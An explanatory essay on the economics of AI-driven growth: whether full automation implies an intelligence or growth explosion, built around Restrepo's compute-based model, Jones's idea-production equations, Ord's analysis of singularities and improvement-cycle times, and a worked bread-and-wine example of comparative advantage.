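# Does rapid AI-driven growth need an intelligence explosion or a growth explosion? The role of compute

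## The claim and the economics behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability grows at an ever higher percentage rate. A growth explosion is the same pattern in economic output. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether either would follow once machines can do all the work people do. Much of the disagreement concerns compute, the amount of computing work an economy's chips can do per unit of time.

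The expectation of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought that people would build the first machine of superhuman intelligence and that such machines would design all the later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the central passage of this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

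Ord points out that the argument has an unstated step, which is that the design process has to repeat, with each machine building its successor. Even repetition does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than 22 percent better than the original. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) challenge Good's "unquestionably" more generally: the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs into a bottleneck.

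Good's account already included compute. In the earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". Such a machine would get more intelligence from the same hardware and would also have more hardware, which somebody has to supply.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a recipe for turning compute into every kind of economically valuable work. Using that recipe still requires hardware. Once AI does all the essential work, Restrepo argues, output grows in step with compute, and compute also sets the pace of technological progress if AI does the research. An intelligence or growth explosion does not necessarily follow, because it would take "an exploding amount of compute". His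 argument leaves an explosion possible but raises the question of where the compute would come from.

Others doubt that an explosion needs growing compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. Progress still showed self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of the simulations. Growth economists also disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect slow-improving human labour to hold growth back, whereas Tom Davidson and colleagues find that output could approach infinity in finite time despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

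### Growth rates, production and elasticities

Economists convert a growth rate into an approximate doubling time with the "rule of 70", which divides 70 by the yearly percentage rate. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, so it has doubled roughly every 35 years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010 (the pattern known as Moore's law), which is about 35 percent growth a year by the same rule.

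A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves that a given number of ovens and bakers can make in a day. Restrepo's version gives the economy's total output for any combination of quantities of each type of work.

Production has constant returns to scale if doubling every input exactly doubles output. The usual justification, set out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), is that building a second factory identical to the first, on identical land and with identical machines and workers, should double output. The second factory does not need a second blueprint, because ideas are "nonrival", meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. So if the economy doubles its factories and also improves the blueprint, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and every feedback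 argument in the debate relies on it at some point.

An elasticity is roughly the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by one percent. If output equals an input raised to the power 0.3, the elasticity is 0.3, and doubling the input raises output by only 23 percent.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Below a threshold of 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. Suppose a plant has machines doing one task and people doing another, the two tasks are equally important, and σ is 0.5. If 100 machines and 100 workers make 100 units a day, 200 machines and the same workers make 133. With a million machines, the plant makes just under 200 units, and adding more machines never raises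 output above 200.

At the other extreme, enough of one input can always make up for a lack of another. Tadepalli objects to models of AI research that assume this, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The value of σ determines whether many adequate AI researchers can replace a few outstanding ones, or the human part of a laboratory's work.

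Effective compute is the product of compute, written Q, and algorithmic efficiency, written S, which is the amount of useful AI work that one unit of compute yields. Suppose an insurer wants its AI system to process twice as many claims an hour. It can raise Q by buying a second set of chips or by replacing its chips with new ones that run twice as fast. Or it can raise S if its engineers find a program that needs half as much computation per claim.

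In Restrepo's notation, a better program lowers α, the compute needed to do one unit of a task that a person could do. Both kinds of progress are currently fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and how much of the training process each estimate covers.

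### Why growth theory leads back to population

Restrepo's model descends from a theory in which people, rather than chips, limit growth. Earlier growth models had implied that a larger research effort would bring permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that industrial economies contradicted this, because their research had expanded enormously without growth speeding up. He proposed a modified model in which the long-run growth rate depends on factors that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

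Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. People produce the ideas, so the stock depends on how many people do research. For income per person to keep growing, the number of researchers must keep growing. Researchers can become a larger share of the population for a while, but that share cannot exceed 100%, so eventually their number grows only as fast as the population.

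In symbols, let Z be the level of technology, the stock of productive knowledge that multiplies output, and let R be the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

growth rate of Z = R^λ × Z^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles progress. The exponent β captures diminishing returns to research. When β is above zero, each percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. For Z to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so R^λ must grow as fast as Z^β. The long-run growth rate of technology is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the research workforce must grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year.

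The evidence for a positive β is fairly strong. Jones reports work with Nicholas Bloom and others on how much research effort each gain has required. Over about half a century from the early 1970s, the effort needed to double transistor density rose by a factor of 18. Even so, chips were an easy case, with a β of about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the whole US economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

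By Jones's rough accounting, population growth supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent a year by which US income per person has grown since the 1950s. More schooling, higher employment, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research supplied nearly all the rest. But each of these has a limit. Time in school, for example, can't exceed a lifetime. If they stop rising and the workforce keeps growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth in living standards drops to about 0.3 percent a year. If the population shrinks, the stock of knowledge in the model levels off. A shrinking population is plausible, since women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population stable.

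For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop made growth speed up. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years growth had been roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, relay the view that growth kept accelerating until the demographic transition around 1900, though they acknowledge a dispute about how reliable the data on the distant past are. After the transition, richer societies had smaller families. More people still meant more ideas, but higher output no longer brought more people.

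### What changes if compute can do the work

A firm with more money can order more chips, but a country with more income can't increase its number of trained adults in proportion. Erdil and Besiroglu call inputs like chips "accumulable" because reinvesting output increases the stock. They estimate that hardware matching the human brain's rate of computation cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. This figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes, and the hardware would replace a worker only if AI software used it as efficiently as the brain does. Still, it suggests why AI could restore the broken feedback loop. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises Tom Davidson's version of the argument, in which ideas used to bring more people, who had more ideas, and could now bring more AI systems, which would have more ideas.

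Ord shows how this enters Jones's equation. If AI does all the research, research labour equals compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so Q × S replaces R. The research workforce can then grow if somebody supplies more compute, or if the AI systems discover better algorithms and so increase their own effective numbers. Better algorithms need no new chips, and most arguments for a purely software-driven explosion rely on them.

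What the equations predict depends largely on how they treat compute. Jones considers an economy where machines replace people in every task, in both production and research, and where output pays for the machines. Knowledge and income then become infinite at a finite date, provided there is no limit to how productive ideas can get. Restrepo uses the same kind of research equation but gets steady growth, because compute in his model follows a path that output does not affect.

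His conclusion therefore rests on premises that are open to challenge from both sides. If output can pay for more compute, or if algorithms go on improving, growth could be faster than he predicts and might explode. If some essential work resists automation, or if land or minerals run short, output could fall behind compute. The premises are these:

- AI systems take over all the essential work. Restrepo assumes that α becomes finite for every task, so that enough compute could do anything a person does. He then shows that as compute grows the economy automates all "bottleneck" work, the work that must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit.
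- Compute grows at a rate that nothing in the model can change. For the basic result it only has to grow without bound. When AI also does research, Restrepo assumes a constant percentage rate.
- Algorithms eventually stop improving. Each α settles at a fixed value above zero, after which only more compute can increase the amount of work that AI does.
- Ideas get harder to find, so β is above zero. If β were zero, a steadily growing research effort would push the growth rate itself up without end.
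- Nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. Where work is physical, Restrepo lets Q stand for a bundle of computing power and energy with which computers control machines. Land and other finite resources have no separate place in the production function, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

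## What counts as an explosion

If Restrepo is right that output will grow in step with compute, and the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, output would rise by 230 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent for the world economy today. Writers would disagree about whether to call this an explosion, because the growth rate would be enormous but constant. Some use the word for very fast growth. Others use it for a growth rate that keeps rising, or for a finite-time singularity, a path that reaches infinity at a definite date.

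Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by its speed, which must be about ten times what is typical of today's most advanced economies. More precisely, gross world product, the output of all countries together, must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters. If a war halved world output and rebuilding then raised it by 60 percent in a year, output would still be a fifth below its old peak, so the year would not count.

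Defining an explosion by speed alone groups together very different kinds of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu treat two of their models as support for explosive growth. Growth keeps accelerating in one, while in the other, which has constant returns to scale and no technological progress, it settles at a steady rate that can exceed 30 percent a year.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines explosive growth as super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. It finds that this happens when feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the standard equations, such growth is hyperbolic and heads for infinity at a finite date. An earlier report by Tom Davidson, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, instead used a threshold of 30 percent growth a year.

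Cunningham and colleagues have the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) has a much weaker definition. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* as AI-driven progress speeding up so much that years of advances happen within months. A single lasting speed-up could meet that description. Ord notes that if AI made research run ten times faster and changed nothing else, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the basic shape of the curve would stay the same.

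### The three growth regimes

One equation shows how a rising growth rate and a singularity are related:

dy/dt = k × y^r

Here y is the quantity that grows, such as output or algorithmic efficiency, dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r determines how the additions respond as y gets bigger. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, which is k × y^(r−1). There are three cases:

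- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as y rises. With r at 0, y gains the same amount every year. With r at 0.5, it grows roughly as the square of time.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is always k, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as y rises, and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

The last result is surprising, since every step is finite. Suppose r = 1 + ε, with ε = 0.5, and the economy is currently growing by 3 percent a year. Its first doubling takes about 19.5 years. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The second takes about 13.8 years and the third about 9.8. Because these times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

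To get the total directly, note that adding a small amount dy takes a time of dy / (k × y^(1+ε)). Summing these times from today's y to infinity gives 1 / (ε × k × y^ε), and k × y^ε is today's growth rate. So:

time left = 1 / (ε × current growth rate)

With ε at 0.5, an economy growing by 3 percent a year would reach a singularity in about 67 years, and one growing by 30 percent would reach it in about 7. The same economy could go from the first growth rate to the second in 60 years, during which its output would rise 100-fold. With ε at 0.1, an economy growing by 3 percent would take 333 years to reach a singularity, so an economy can be on course for one and show nothing unusual for generations.

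AI software starts from much faster growth. Li and colleagues apply the formula to an illustrative doubling time of 4.5 months and an illustrative ε of 0.39, and get a singularity in under 17 months. When they also let discoveries arrive at random, the threshold for an explosion doesn't change, but the date of the singularity becomes uncertain. As that date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the time remaining.

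Hyperbolic growth has a poor record as a literal forecast. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the population becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on AI explosions expects a real infinity either. A hyperbola can still describe a long period of growth better than an exponential, but something outside the model must slow the growth before the date of the singularity.

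### Acceleration without a singularity

In the equation above, any growth rate that rises with y leads to a singularity. Ord's paper, which Ord published with the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, shows that this follows from the choice of a power of y. He replaces k × y^r with a general function f(y), which is always positive, and asks how long y takes to climb from its present value, y₀, to infinity:

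time to infinity = ∫ dy / f(y), from y₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this "blow-up integral" is finite. Otherwise, y never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

If dy/dt = y × log(y), the growth rate, log(y), rises without limit, but y stays finite at every date because the integral of 1/(y × log(y)) from y₀ to infinity is infinite. The variable y follows a double exponential path, y₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three.

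Ord suggests how such a path might come about. Let y be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of y, because researchers learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to y × log(y). Ray Kurzweil, though known for predicting a "technological singularity", also preferred this form because it avoids infinity. However, raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 would bring the singularity back, and Ord concedes that diminishing returns could easily slow growth to below this narrow range.

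The distinction affects what one can conclude from data. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months. If that pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, but anyone who assumed that f is a power of y would infer that a singularity was coming. The blow-up integral runs to infinity, so one cannot tell from measurements over a limited range whether it converges unless one already knows the form of f.

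### The time round the loop

Ord's stronger argument is about how long each round of improvement takes. In the equations so far, every gain feeds back instantly, but a real AI system has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity. For example, suppose each round adds y², where y is the current level. The continuous version of this rule gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In separate rounds, y goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but y is still finite after any number of rounds.

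A singularity therefore needs the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Since the researchers run on these computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years.

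A singularity requires the total time taken by all rounds of improvement to be finite, so it is not enough for each round to be shorter than the last. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows without limit, and no gain per round, however large, produces a singularity. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even small, shrinking gains are enough, provided their sum has no upper limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that a bigger improvement in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner, and that the cost of validating improvements may rise.

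Li and colleagues reach a similar result without separate rounds. They assume that a better algorithm helps with research only after a fixed delay, while the difficulty of further discoveries depends on the current frontier. Any delay removes the singularity, but growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and λ/β at 1.386, the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, an efficiency of 100 would grow to roughly 10,000 after six months and 100 million after a year.

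#### Training runs and chip factories

Training runs take months. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model every three months and each model doubles algorithmic efficiency. With four rounds a year, efficiency grows at a steady 16-fold a year. If the laboratory then cuts each round to a week and still doubles efficiency every time, efficiency grows more than four quadrillion-fold a year. The growth rate rises while the rounds are getting shorter and stops rising once they reach a week. A minimum training time therefore prevents a singularity, but if the minimum is short, growth can still be so fast that the difference wouldn't matter in practice.

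Chip factories are a tighter constraint. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* compares three feedback loops, through software, chip design and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, mainly from training new models, and the production loop has the longest, from building new factories. Ord adds that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips, could take decades.

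Suppose each new generation of chip factories takes two years to build and doubles the world's chip output. Output then rises 32-fold in a decade, or 41 percent a year. Growth could be faster if each generation added more, since the argument doesn't limit how many factories can be built at once. But a singularity would require construction time to fall towards zero. An explosion that depends on more chips has to wait for factories to be built, unlike one that depends only on better algorithms.

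Some improvement loops take only seconds. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program around a model that manages its tools and steps, and use the new version at once. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover a system that also has an instant loop like this. Ord argues that such loops are only a small part of what improves AI, and would soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. The mathematics doesn't establish this judgement about AI research, but it is plausible because an exception would need an instant loop that never stopped producing gains.

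Ord finds it plausible that each round will raise capability by a similar proportion and that rounds will have a minimum length. An explosion would then start at the steady pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster steady pace, and level off as capability nears some limit. The growth rate would rise for a while, but there would be no singularity.

### Capability, efficiency and output

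These definitions also need a quantity to apply to. Many models of an intelligence explosion track algorithmic efficiency, S. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies are no more intelligent. Ord calls unlimited growth of this kind an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even unlimited copies might do poorly on tasks with no clear way to score the results.

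Capability is harder to track because it has no natural unit. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by odds. Whether a capability's growth rate is rising can therefore depend on the scale. The choice of scale matters less for a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity at the same time.

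Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though its score only rises to 100 percent. Ord thinks this is somewhat true of the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Cunningham and colleagues mention the time horizon as one of two common capability measures, so their definition, taken literally, could count perfect reliability at routine computer work as an intelligence explosion.

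Output is easier to define, and Erdil and Besiroglu specify the figures that statistical agencies produce. But improvements in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on those figures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI systems might become superb at optimisation problems whose answers are easy to check while improving much more slowly at everything else.

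### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for when AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Holding these inputs fixed isolates the AI systems' contribution. Otherwise, if a laboratory triples its chips and its progress speeds up, the extra chips may account for all of the speedup.

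The condition depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in the amount of new progress per year when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. If that increase is more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If it is exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and if it is less, the growth rate falls. If the elasticity is constant, it equals the exponent r in the growth equation, and self-sustaining acceleration leads to a singularity.

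In practice it may well change, which would make the acceleration a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose running an AI model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute that process uses to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, a process that already runs at half its theoretical maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

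Fully automating AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas may still get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues judge from a rough calibration that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appears to be strengthening.

Of these ideas, self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute challenges Restrepo's argument most directly, because it would allow an intelligence explosion without an explosion in compute. But an acceleration can also count as self-sustaining when it relies on a growing stock of chips. This is possible in Cunningham and colleagues' larger model, where output pays for chips and data, so compute is no longer an outside input.

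### A hard case

The table compares an economy that grows by 50 percent a year for a decade with two others that start at 3 percent growth.

| Path | Growth above 30 percent a year? | Rate keeps rising? | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent a year for a decade | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every year | Only after 270 years | Yes | No |
| dy/dt = k × y^1.5 | After about 60 years | Yes | Yes, after about 67 years |

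By the end of the decade, the first economy produces 58 times as much as at the start. Erdil and Besiroglu would call every one of those years explosive, but by the standard of Davidson and colleagues none of them is, because the growth rate never rises. Growth in the second row's economy is explosive only by the standard of Davidson and colleagues, and its citizens might not notice anything unusual in their lifetimes.

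An economy's growth rate must rise to get from 3 percent to 50 percent, but if it then stays at 50 percent, growth from then on is exponential, only faster than before. Strictly, ten years of data cannot rule out later acceleration. Ord admits that his categories describe what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and that they may fit less well once growth meets real limits.

How much compute an explosion needs depends on how it is defined. If output grows in proportion to compute, a decade of 50 percent annual growth needs 58 times as much compute by the end. At its current pace, the stock of chips would grow that much in about three and a half years. Growth could therefore be explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's test even if compute grew more slowly than it does now. If the definition requires a growth rate that keeps rising, compute growth would have to accelerate too, unless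 better algorithms or other technology made up the difference.

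## Why output would grow in step with compute after full automation

The claim that output grows in proportion to compute comes from the first half of Restrepo's chapter, which considers only the production of goods and services, not scientific research. The model assumes that people or compute can do each type of work, and that both go wherever they add the most to output. Restrepo then asks what happens as compute grows without limit.

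### People and compute in the same task

The model starts from a list of every type of valuable work. For each type i, the quantity done is:

X(i) = L(i) + Q(i) / α(i)

L(i) is the number of people doing this work, and Q(i) is the compute assigned to it. One person does one unit of work per unit of time, and α(i) is the number of units of compute needed to do the same. If α(i) is infinite, no amount of compute can do the work.

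The plus sign reflects a strong assumption that people and compute are perfect substitutes within any one type of work, so that one can always replace the other at the same rate. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, defend a similar assumption by arguing that identical instructions should have identical results, whether they come from a brain or a computer. But the argument works only if the types of work are narrow. Suppose a job has two steps and software can do only the first. People and software then look like complements in the job as a whole until software can do the second step too.

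Restrepo assumes little about F, the production function that turns these quantities into total output, Y. F has constant returns to scale, and more of any type of work raises output, though by less and less. Each person has a skill that covers certain types of work, and the number of people with each skill never changes. At any moment the economy has a limited amount of compute, so compute used for one purpose can't be used for another.

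With AGI, the compute needed to do any piece of work, α, is finite, but some work may need so much that nobody would use compute for it. Restrepo treats work that seems to need a human touch as having a high but finite α. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and argues that enough compute could make up for whatever it lacks.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

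For output to grow without limit, bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable. Restrepo calls other work supplementary, meaning that output can grow without limit while both the quantity of that work and the value of one extra unit of it stay below some ceiling.

His possible examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions and keeping order. For supplementary work, he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, because the line between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want and what alternatives they will have.

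As a simple example of supplementary work, suppose 100 musicians can each give one concert and do no other work, and listeners always value a concert as much as one unit of any other output. One unit of compute makes one unit of other output, but an AI concert takes four. Nobody would use compute for concerts, because the four units needed for one could make four units of other output instead. With Q units of compute, total output is Q + 100, so output can grow forever while the number of concerts stays at 100.

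The word "bottleneck" has caused confusion, as Benzell and Fradkin discuss in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's chapter. Fradkin recalls that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented the chapter wanted him to rename the concept. They understood a bottleneck as a step in a present-day process that AI can't yet do, whereas Restrepo's definition doesn't depend on who does the work. Benzell suggests as a rule of thumb that work is a bottleneck if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 or less. Restrepo's definition is broader. If σ is constant at 2, output can grow without limit while one input stays fixed, but an extra unit of that input becomes ever more valuable, so the input still counts as a bottleneck.

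### An economy of bread and wine

Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his chapter, asks whether AI should make bread and leave wine to people. The question is easier to answer with numbers. Let the economy's output be:

Y = √(bread × wine)

Doubling both bread and wine doubles output, so returns are constant. Both goods are bottlenecks, because if wine stays fixed while bread grows without limit, an extra unit of wine becomes ever more valuable. Each of 100 workers can make one unit of either good a day. A unit of bread takes one unit of compute, and a unit of wine takes four. Without compute, 50 workers make bread, 50 make wine, and output is 50.

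Making a unit of wine with compute means giving up four units of bread, compared with only one when a worker makes it. Because people give up less bread, they have a comparative advantage in wine, and the first compute goes into bread. As compute replaces bakers, they move into winemaking, which keeps the quantities of bread and wine equal. Output is (Q + 100)/2 until Q reaches 100, when every worker makes wine.

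From there until Q reaches 400, compute makes all the bread and people make all the wine. Wine production cannot rise above 100, so output is √(Q × 100), or 10√Q. Quadrupling compute from 100 to 400 only doubles output, from 100 to 200.

Once compute exceeds 400 units, the economy uses it for wine as well, and output is (Q + 400)/4. Raising compute tenfold, from 4,000 to 40,000, now raises output about ninefold, from 1,100 to 10,100.

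| Compute | Who makes bread | Who makes wine | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | Compute | People | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | Compute | People | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | Compute | People and compute | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | Compute | People and compute | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

The wage is what one more worker would add to output. It doubles while wine gets scarcer relative to bread, and stops rising once compute can relieve the shortage. After that, the 100 workers earn 100 in total however large the economy becomes, so their share of output falls towards zero as it grows.

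### Why comparative advantage does not reserve work for people

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is the standard argument for specialisation in trade. Two countries gain if each makes the goods for which it gives up less of other goods than the other country would, even if one is better at making everything. If AI is like a very productive foreign country, the principle might seem to imply that people would always keep the work in which they have a comparative advantage.

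In the example, AI and people specialise completely while Q is between 100 and 400. When Q is 100, an extra unit of wine adds 0.5 to output, but the four units of compute needed to make it would add 2 if they made bread instead. When Q reaches 400, wine is scarce relative to bread, so an extra unit of wine adds 1, the same as four units of compute spent on bread. With more compute than this, output is higher if machines make some of the wine.

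If compute still made only bread, output would still be 10√Q. With 40,000 units of compute, that is 2,000, about a fifth of what the economy can produce if compute makes wine too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country makes both goods and determines their relative price. Comparative advantage still leads people in the bread and wine economy to specialise in wine, but it doesn't stop machines from making wine too.

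Machines would still start making wine if it took more compute, only later. If a unit of wine took 4,000 units of compute instead of four, they would start when Q reached 400,000. In general, they start when Q reaches 100 times the compute needed for a unit of wine, so people would always make all the wine only if that amount were infinite.

Restrepo proves the same for any number of bottlenecks. Output can grow without limit, because the economy could always use compute to do every type of work. If only people work on a bottleneck, their limited number limits the quantity of that work, so by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of an extra unit must grow without limit. The value of a unit of compute cannot rise once algorithms have stopped improving, because compute only becomes more abundant. Eventually an extra unit of the work is worth more than the compute needed to do it, and moving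 compute there raises output.

The proof doesn't show when this would happen, and it assumes that nothing stops compute from moving to its most valuable use. A law that reserved winemaking for people would have the same effect on output as if automating winemaking required infinite compute.

### From many tasks to one resource

Once compute contributes to every type of work, the economy behaves as if it had a single resource. Each winemaker in the example saves four units of compute, so 100 winemakers are equivalent to 400 more units. The economy then has Q + 400 units to divide between bread and wine. The best division is half to each, which makes (Q + 400)/2 units of bread and (Q + 400)/8 units of wine. The square root of their product is (Q + 400)/4.

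The general derivation has the same steps. Multiplying the equation for each type of work by its compute cost gives:

α(i) × X(i) = Q(i) + α(i) × L(i)

The right-hand side measures everything assigned to the task in units of compute. Since compute can move freely between tasks, output depends only on the total across tasks. With constant returns, doubling this total lets the economy double every type of work, which doubles output. Output is therefore a constant, A, times the total.

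People add the most if they do whichever work would otherwise take the most compute. Restrepo calls the compute that a person saves in this way the compute-equivalent units of their skill. Let H(s) be the number of people with skill s and CEU(s) the compute-equivalent units of each. If all work is a bottleneck, then:

Y = A × (Q + sum over all skills of CEU(s) × H(s))

Before full automation, compute and labour could multiply each other's contributions, as they did when output was √(Q × 100), but afterwards their contributions are only added together. Supplementary work that people still do adds a term to output, like the musicians' 100. That term has an upper limit, so it becomes negligible as compute grows.

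Because the human part of the sum is constant, output grows a little more slowly than compute, but the gap between their growth rates closes over time. In the bread and wine economy, a 10 percent increase in compute raises output by 5 percent when Q is 400, by 9.1 percent when Q is 4,000 and by 9.9 percent when Q is 40,000. Output can keep growing this way forever without further improvement in technology.

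Output would grow nearly in step with compute only once human work made up a small part of the sum. Restrepo measures compute in flops, or basic arithmetic operations per second, and suggests that one person is equivalent to 10^15 to 10^18 flops. Eight billion people would then be equivalent to between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27 flops. He puts existing compute at 10^21 flops, based on an estimate for early 2023, which is thousands of times less than even the lower total. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, compute would match the lower total about seven and a half years after that date and the higher one after about 13 years. Until then, even with AGI, human work would make up most of the sum, and output would grow much more slowly than compute. These dates assume AI software about as efficient as the brain.

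### The hardware–software model

A different model leads to the same conclusion. It divides production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Human muscles, machines and chips are hardware, while human thinking and computer programs are software. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka developed this framework, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use it to study growth and the risk of human extinction from AI. Leaving out human physical labour and a constant, their production function for a fully automated economy is:

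Y = F(K, Z × (h × N + S × Q))

K is the stock of machines, including chips and robots. In the inner brackets, human thinking is the number of people, N, times their average skill, h, and digital thinking is compute times algorithmic efficiency. Technology, Z, makes both kinds of thinking more productive. Hardware and software are complements (σ is below 1), so a shortage of either limits output.

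The plus sign again represents full automation because it lets digital thinking replace human thinking. The economy can keep building more chips per person, while each person has only one brain, so the human term becomes negligible. As chips accumulate and technology improves, instructions become more abundant than the machines that carry them out. Hardware is then the scarce input, and output approaches a constant multiple of K, so it grows in proportion to compute and robots.

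If some essential thinking still requires a person, human and digital thinking are complements, and extra compute eventually adds little to output. Output then depends on machines combined with human thinking (Z × h × N), and long-run growth requires technology that makes people more productive at the work machines can't do.

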